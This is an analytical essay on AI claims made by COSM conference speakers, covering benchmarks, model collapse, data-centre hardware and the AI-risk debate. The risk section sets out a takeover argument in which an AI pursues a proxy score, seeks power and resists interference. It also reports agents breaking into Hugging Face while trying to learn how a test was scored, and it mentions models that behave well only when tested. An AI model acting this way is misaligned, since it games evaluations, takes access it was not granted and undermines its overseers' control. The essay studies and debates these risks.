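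The argument probably errs in assuming that a system that learns by induction can only do induction. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel. To predict the next word after "the murderer is", a model would have to work out who did it. Training rewards whatever internal process makes the prediction accurate, and that process may include weighing explanations. Larson told the COSM audience that solving a murder mystery was one of the things no machine could do without a capacity for inference.

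"Abduction" is also too vague to support the argument. A review published by the Independent Institute points out that philosophers disagree about what abduction is and how people use it, while Larson places it "at the center of all intelligence". If it means whatever machines cannot yet do, the claim that machines lack it is true by definition. Researchers have tried to program narrower versions, such as the abductive logic programming of the 1980s and 1990s, which The Next Web (2021) describes as flawed.

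Larson's best example is Copernicus. Astronomers had spent centuries fitting data to a model with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's first sun-centred model did not predict the planets' positions any better. Larson argued that a system that only fitted the data would have kept improving the wrong theory. This is a serious point about discovery, although Copernicus knew that Aristarchus of Samos had put the sun at the centre about 1,800 years earlier. AI models have since found unexpected ideas in mathematics, such as the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but a mathematician can check a proof straight away, whereas Copernicus's theory took decades of new observations to vindicate. It is harder to choose well among theories when the evidence doesn't yet favour any of them, and the proofs don't show whether AI can do that.

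### Adversarial questions

At COSM 2022, George Montañez argued for adversarial questions on the grounds that the failures they expose usually show "no understanding whatsoever". In the LaMDA conversation, for example, LaMDA was told about a film robot that became conscious when lightning struck it, and replied that it was a bit afraid of lightning and wasn't sure "that would work for me". Mind Matters objected that if LaMDA needed lightning to become sentient, it couldn't already feel fear. But LaMDA claimed it was already sentient, so its reply is at least consistent.

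The method itself is sound, and psychologists have long used something like it. In an episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed how methods for studying babies and animals can help test AI. One example from the episode is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was watching the questioner's posture.

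On written questions, however, Montañez's method no longer separates machines from people as clearly as it did in 2022. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning, including trick questions. Nine people without special training, a small sample, averaged 83.7 per cent. Models once scored far lower, but Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 81.9 per cent, and the test's makers have since crossed out their statement that people beat every model.

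*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a broader test from Google, put 544 questions to 18 models. The researchers chose questions that are easy to explain and solve, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

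The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model was right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The five averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure, and some weaker models did far worse. A model that had a 97 per cent chance of being right each time, and made errors at random, would get four in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89), so occasional slips would produce roughly the drop observed. A model that did not understand some type of question ought to fail all the variants, and none of the top five did so on any group of related questions.

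These slips still matter, especially in long jobs. A worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, without checking the work, will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. Mind Matters News quoted Marcus as arguing in 2025 that making models bigger had not helped much with "core weaknesses around reliability". The Google results partly support him, because they show that a model's best performance is a poor guide to how dependable it is.

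Vision is the clearest remaining weakness, accounting for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Google's test. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people find easy. Montañez could fairly use such results against Kurzweil's claim that AI can match every human skill. They are weaker evidence that models understand nothing, since a system can misread a picture and still reason well from that misreading.

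### Training on a model's own output

In 2023, Montañez argued that whatever ChatGPT does must be different from what people do, because if it were trained only on its own outputs, "it would very quickly devolve". Researchers call this decline model collapse.

Suppose you have 100 essays about swans, and one of them mentions a black swan. You train a model that reproduces these proportions perfectly, and it writes 100 new essays. Each has a 1 per cent chance of mentioning a black swan, so the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If you train each later model only on the essays written by the one before it, a black swan that is lost can never come back. The chance that it has vanished rises to about 53 per cent after two generations and to more than 80 per cent after ten. Rare details disappear first, and eventually all the essays are alike.

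*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The researchers trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, the models got worse over the generations. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original text each time, performance declined only slightly.

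The experiment supports Montañez's prediction about a sealed room, but Mind Matters News made broader claims. Its *Model Collapse* (2023), published in the month of COSM 2023, reported that researchers had spotted model collapse "in ChatGPT and Google's Bard", but the language model in the experiment was OPT-125m. In August 2024, Mind Matters called collapse a "hard limit" and doubted that anyone could solve it.

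By then other researchers had found a fairly simple remedy, which was to keep the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive small language models on children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed as good or improved when the output was added to it. The extra data was not the only reason, since models trained on large datasets made only of model output still got worse.

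They also worked out why in a simple mathematical model. If the first generation's error is E and new data replace old, the error after *n* generations is *n*E, which grows without limit. If data accumulate instead, the *i*th generation's output makes up only 1/*i* of the training set and adds E/*i*² to the error. The total is E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds about 1.64E.

Even with the original data kept, a face-generating program in the same study still lost details such as glasses, though much more slowly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) cites research suggesting that even a small share of synthetic data can cause harm and that larger models may be more vulnerable. It also describes ways to limit the damage, including keeping the proportion of real data high enough and using watermarks that help developers filter out machine-written text. Developers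 have to look after their data, but they have no reason to throw away the human writing they already hold.

Machines can also learn from their own output when something outside the model checks it. Kurzweil's favourite example at COSM 2019 was the Go program AlphaGo Zero. He said that it received no information about the game and "after three days defeated every human", but its makers gave it the rules, and the opponent it beat after three days, by 100 games to none, was an earlier version of AlphaGo. Montañez correctly objected on the panel that "a human must define the incentive structure", but AlphaGo Zero's training data consisted entirely of games it had played against itself. It did not degenerate, because the rules determined who had won each game and training favoured the moves that led to wins.

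Developers now use the same approach with language models. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this raised one model's score on a demanding school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. People chose the problems and decided what counted as correct, but the model was not limited to what they could do themselves, just as AlphaGo Zero was not limited to its programmers' skill at Go. The method is harder to apply where no program can check the answer, as with an essay or a business decision. Badly specified goals are a separate problem, which AI safety researchers have studied at length.

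### Gilder on data centres

George Gilder objects to the machines that run AI. On its 2024 page, COSM looks forward to "cool personal supercomputers" that will free people from "giant centralized data centers", and to an intelligence "distributed as widely as human minds". Gilder opened that year's meeting with a talk called "Beyond Chips, Silicon, and Data Centers".

The technical case starts with chip manufacturers, who print many chips on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it up. Data centres then wire thousands of these chips back together, and moving data between them takes time and energy. A wafer-scale processor avoids some of this because it is made from an uncut wafer. In Mind Matters News' *COSM 2024*, Gilder predicted that engineers would go on to replace silicon with graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and fit a data centre onto a sheet 8 to 12 inches across.

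Cerebras, whose founders spoke at COSM in 2021, already sells wafer-scale processors, but they use silicon. Gilder expected the technology to replace large data centres, but customers mostly run it in data centres, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. Graphene is much further from commercial use. Ordinary graphene conducts so well that a transistor made from it won't switch off properly. In 2024 a team led by Walt de Heer, who spoke at COSM that year, reported a form of graphene without this defect, but it is still a laboratory material.

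The industry has so far moved in the opposite direction from Gilder's forecast. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, covering data centres, equipment, energy and long leases as well as some unrelated items. Gilder could still be right that much of this spending is wasteful. People can already run smaller models on laptops and phones, but training the largest models is harder to spread out because the processors have to exchange results constantly.

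But even if Gilder is right about the hardware, it doesn't follow that AI will stop short of human intelligence. A data centre that fitted on a sheet of graphene would make computing far cheaper, and Kurzweil's forecasts depend on computing getting cheaper.

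## AI risk at COSM and in AI safety research

Kurzweil encouraged COSM audiences to look forward to machines that surpass us. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Facebook's first outside investor, told the 2021 meeting that such machines would probably be bad for us. His reasons were similar to those of the AI safety community, the researchers and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

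### Thiel on "friendly" AI

According to Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider*, Thiel described AGI as "superhuman software that can do everything that we can do" and doubted that it would be friendly, meaning that it "won't kill us". He said that human minds are a tiny subset of the possible minds, and that programmers would have to search this huge space for a friendly one, although friendliness is hard to measure and so hard to program. They might end up with something that wanted "to turn people into dinosaurs instead of curing cancer".

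Thiel compared this with the fine-tuning argument in cosmology, which is based on the observation that the laws of physics seem delicately adjusted to allow life. That adjustment, whether by God or by chance, is in the past, and we would not be here if it had gone wrong. With friendly AI, he said, "the fine tuning is in the future". Our existence is no evidence that we will get it right, and he thought the odds were "massively against us".

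The word "friendly" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a 2008 essay, he described all human minds as a tiny circle on a map of possible minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Thiel knew this school of thought well. He was funding Yudkowsky's institute by 2005, according to Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious* (2025).

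The size of the space of possible minds proves less than Thiel suggested. Suppose a mind is friendly only if it has the right answer to each of 20 yes-or-no questions about values. A mind chosen at random would pass about once in a million tries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), but developers don't choose at random. If training gets each answer right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the mind will pass about 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy, it will pass only about 36 per cent of the time. The odds therefore depend on how accurately training can instil the right values, which can't be inferred from the number of possible minds.

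Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a related objection in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). The great majority of possible ways to fit a set of training examples fail on new examples, so a simple count would predict that neural networks never work outside their training data, but in practice they often do.

### Misleading headlines and a doubtful quotation

Mind Matters headlined its report "Why Friendly Super-AI Won't Happen", which a reader could easily take to mean that super-AI won't happen. It also ran a headline in which Thiel says that AGI "isn't happening", though he had called that question "above my pay grade". Mind Matters added that he "noticeably, isn't betting on this one", but his venture firm was an early investor in DeepMind, and OpenAI named him among its backers when it launched in 2015.

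Thiel said that enthusiasm for AGI had faded among people he knew in Silicon Valley. The Next Web's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* (2021) took similar remarks as a sign that hype was giving way to doubt. But at COSM, Thiel said these people wanted to slow down and were "all talking about existential risks". They seem to have been worried that AGI would arrive, so their loss of enthusiasm is little reason to think it won't.

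A 2019 quotation attributed to Peter Thiel is more doubtful. In *Tech Entrepreneur Peter Thiel says Silicon Valley is losing its touch*, O'Leary reported from the conference that Thiel dismissed the idea of machines replacing workers, and quoted him as saying, "Machines are not going to take over the universe." Mind Matters' published transcript of his talk and the questions afterwards, *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel*, contains no such remark. In the transcript, Thiel mentioned Hollywood's version of the future, in which "the robots are going to kill you", but replied only that progress might be slower than people thought.

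The line sounds much more like Gilder, who was interviewing Thiel. The quoted passage begins by defining information as "surprisal", a measure of how unexpected a message is, and Econlib quotes Gilder as saying that information theory shows machines can't be minds. In 2019 Gilder also said Google's leaders believed that AI would "project itself into the universe". In remarks Mind Matters published the next year, he denied that AI posed any threat "to human minds or even jobs". O'Leary probably attributed Gilder's words to Thiel, but this is an inference from Gilder's vocabulary and opinions.

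### The dangers COSM speakers accept

Thiel thought that people who worried about AGI were overlooking surveillance. He believed governments and companies were already building crude AI that could watch every detail of people's lives, and would have it long before anyone built AGI. At another event that year, he called surveillance AI a "communist totalitarian technology", according to NBC San Diego. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells governments data-analysis software of the kind he warns about.

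Thiel returned to the subject at COSM in 2022. Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel’s Take on What Has Really Happened With AI* quotes him as saying that China had "perfect face recognition" and that everybody there knew they were being monitored. He said much of this was "barely AI at all", just big data. He called TikTok "basically a weapon" for deranging American society. His claim about face recognition is exaggerated, since no such system is perfect, but the danger remains because people who think they may be watched will censor themselves even if the cameras often miss them.

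Surveillance is the more immediate danger because it already exists, but it is not necessarily the greater one, and people can worry about both. A government that can watch everyone might also be tempted to build a superhuman AI that it can't control.

Thiel's concern about surveillance is part of a wider concern about concentrated power. In 2019 he told the audience that if cryptocurrency was libertarian, "then AI is communist", because it is centralised and "the computer knows more about you, than you know about yourself". Gilder's hostility to data centres has a similar political side. But Thiel, who sat on Facebook's board, also argued that the most likely alternative to the big American companies was even bigger ones controlled by China's Communist Party. He said that Chinese firms copied very quickly, and recalled that the Soviet Union had copied the atomic bomb within four years. China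 was still a theme in 2025, when COSM's programme included a session on the country's use of blockchain as a "strategy for global power".

Marks, a prominent COSM speaker, worries more about too little AI in warfare than too much. He argued in *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020) that the United States should keep developing autonomous weapons, partly because its adversaries will. In contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a leading AI safety organisation, has campaigned for years to ban weapons that choose human targets by themselves.

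COSM's one panel on technology policy, in 2025, had no speaker from a safety organisation. Steve DelBianco of NetChoice moderated, and the panellists were Mark Baisley, a Colorado state senator, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of new technology. Safety campaigners generally want much more regulation. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the physicist Max Tegmark contrasted the lack of regulation for AI companies with the rules drug makers must follow, according to Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026).

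### How a badly chosen goal could lead to catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out the most alarming version of the safety case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Ethics Unwrapped notes, they limit their claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Their argument, which draws on earlier work by Bostrom and others, goes roughly like this:

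1. Developers don't write a modern AI's goals into its code. They train it to get high scores.
2. The score only approximates what the developers want. The system may learn to chase the score itself, or something that happened to go with high scores in training.
3. The difference may not show until the system is in a new situation or has more power.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, gains resources and stops people from interfering.
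5. A system far more capable than people could do these things despite our resistance, and we could lose control or die.

None of these steps requires the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. People have wiped out many species by clearing land for crops, without ill will towards the animals that lived there.

At COSM in 2019, George Montañez objected that people had to define AlphaGo Zero's incentives. According to Mind Matters, he added that after a success, programmers may say they "had no hand in it" even though they set the goal. He meant this to show a limit on what machines can do by themselves. Safety researchers worry about the same dependence on people, because people can set the goal badly.

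Montañez himself gave an example, though as a warning about biased data. An Amazon program for assessing job applicants turned out to be biased against women. Reuters reported in 2018 that the program had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly men's, and marked down those containing the word "women's". Amazon wanted good employees, but it had trained the program to find people who resembled past applicants, so the program could be biased without having any feelings about women.

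But setting the incentives correctly may not be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. The researchers had rewarded what they wanted, yet the agent had learned something else. Montañez is right that people define the incentives, but they don't directly choose the goal that results.

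Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This fits the second step well and the fourth to some extent, because the agents went after access that nobody had meant them to have. It is not evidence for the fifth step, because people discovered and investigated the break-in, and nothing about it suggests that the agents could have resisted being shut down.

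### Does a goal need a self?

Brendan Dixon, a software architect and Bradley Center fellow, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Mind Matters in four parts in October 2025. He summarised it fairly, including its point that a dangerous AI needn't hate us and "just won't care".

Dixon's main objection, in Mind Matters' *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?* (2025), is that "desires and goals require a sense of self," which a machine lacks. He considers two materialist accounts of the mind. On the first, the mind is a by-product of the brain. Dixon argues that since we are conscious before we learn anything, consciousness must then come from the brain's organic arrangement, which computers lack. On the second, consciousness is everywhere in nature, but he sees no reason to think that the electrons in a computer are arranged in the right way to form a mind. He adds that people are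 easily fooled. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly asked to be left alone with ELIZA, a simple chatbot he had written, for a real conversation.

All of this could be true without affecting the case for AI risk. A chess program has no sense of self, but it defends its king and sets traps, and an opponent who assumes it is trying to win will predict its moves better than one who doesn't. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a skeptical blog post about the book, recognises that Yudkowsky and Soares make this subtler argument, which requires only that an AI behave as if it had wants.

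Dixon's own examples support them on this point. In Mind Matters' *The Real Threat AI Poses to Us Is Created by Widespread Abuse* (2025), he lists harms that he thinks deserve more attention, including wrongful arrests based on faulty face recognition, invented cases in legal briefs, and a teenager's suicide, which he says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI did not intend the suicide, and on Dixon's account the chatbot could not have intended it either, because it has no mind. He is right that these victims are real and that a book about future extinction does little for them. But the argument about selves does not support his much stronger claim that "no superintelligent AI is going to destroy all humanity".

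### Better replies to the safety case

Chilson, from the 2025 policy panel, made a stronger case in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the same book. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it, which makes every intelligent system an agent by definition. Google Maps, for example, can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. He says that language models only predict, and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan are conventional software, which engineers design and understand.

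The point about definitions is fair, but the description of agents is out of date. In current agents, the language model usually chooses the next step, and much of the software around it carries out the model's commands and reports the results. Engineers designed that software, but the model's ability to plan came from training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were plainly doing more than predicting text.

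Chilson's best argument concerns the last step. Markets, societies and ecosystems are so complex that nobody can predict them accurately without letting them run, and more computing power may not help much. They also react to interference. A superintelligence trying to take over would therefore face surprises and resistance, and brilliant plans often fail under those conditions. This is a good reason to doubt that "everyone dies" is a near certainty.

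The difficulty of predicting complex systems offers only limited reassurance about AI. Sailors and the animals they brought with them wiped out the dodo without understanding the ecology of Mauritius. An AI would only have to outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, not predict everything. Chilson also points out that markets steer resources without central control and have made us prosperous. But markets serve people largely because businesses need workers and customers, and an economy run by machines might not need people as either.

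The likelihood of catastrophe matters for policy. Chilson says that Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, and would destroy rogue data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. Such measures are very hard to defend unless disaster is close to certain. The title of Jakub Kraus's Lawfare review of their book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), is a more cautious verdict than either side's. A substantial chance of disaster could still justify outside testing and limits on what AI agents may do.

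Other skeptics of extinction risk disagree with Marks about what machines can do. Yann LeCun expects them to surpass humans eventually, though he thinks language models alone won't get there. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They wrote that evolution gave humans that desire, and engineers needn't build it into machines. This argument works well against the fear of a robot uprising as shown in films, but less well against the fourth step above, where an AI seeks power because power is useful for its goal.

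Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the power people give a system matters more than its intelligence. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are careful where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. The argument is weaker for a system that behaves well only during testing, but they regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on.

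Ben Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build AGI, rejects the book's conclusion in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He was once head of research at Yudkowsky's institute, and says he and Yudkowsky tried to reconcile their views without much success.

These positions could still be true if machines came to outperform us at almost every mental task, but Marks's could not, because he rules out superintelligence altogether. If he is wrong about that, his argument gives no reason to expect the machines to be safe.

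### Contact between COSM and safety researchers

Besides Thiel, the clearest link between COSM and AI safety research is Joshua Achiam. COSM scheduled Andrew Mayne to interview him on 19 November 2026 in a session called "AI Boom or Bust?" According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Achiam led the seven-person mission alignment team before becoming OpenAI's chief futurist. The team's job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so its name is slightly misleading. But Achiam has also done technical safety work, including a 2019 paper with Alex Ray and Dario Amodei on how AI systems can learn by trial and error without doing dangerous things. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) counted his exit among several departures from the company's safety and alignment teams. There seems to be no published account of what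 he said at COSM, and the session's title suggests business forecasts more than safety.

Eric Schmidt's 2025 video conversation with Gilder about *Genesis* also seems to have gone unreported. Schmidt had discussed AI risk elsewhere that year. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) covers his concern that AI might reshape democracy or even replace it. In June, according to Fortune (2025), he warned that a country falling behind in AI might consider bombing its rival's data centres to avoid permanent defeat, and described a doctrine of mutual deterrence that could slow both sides down. The doctrine comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Schmidt wrote with Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, although Fortune traces it to a 2021 book. Gilder was therefore talking with someone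 who had recently worked with a leading safety researcher and who took superintelligence seriously enough to plan for a war over it.

Contact has also gone the other way. In July 2024, Peter Biles, a Mind Matters contributor, spent an hour discussing AGI, religion and social media with John Sherman on *For Humanity*, Sherman's podcast about the risk of human extinction from AI. A month later, members of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, were reading *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a partial transcript of a podcast in which Thiel discussed extinction and apocalyptic stories about technology.
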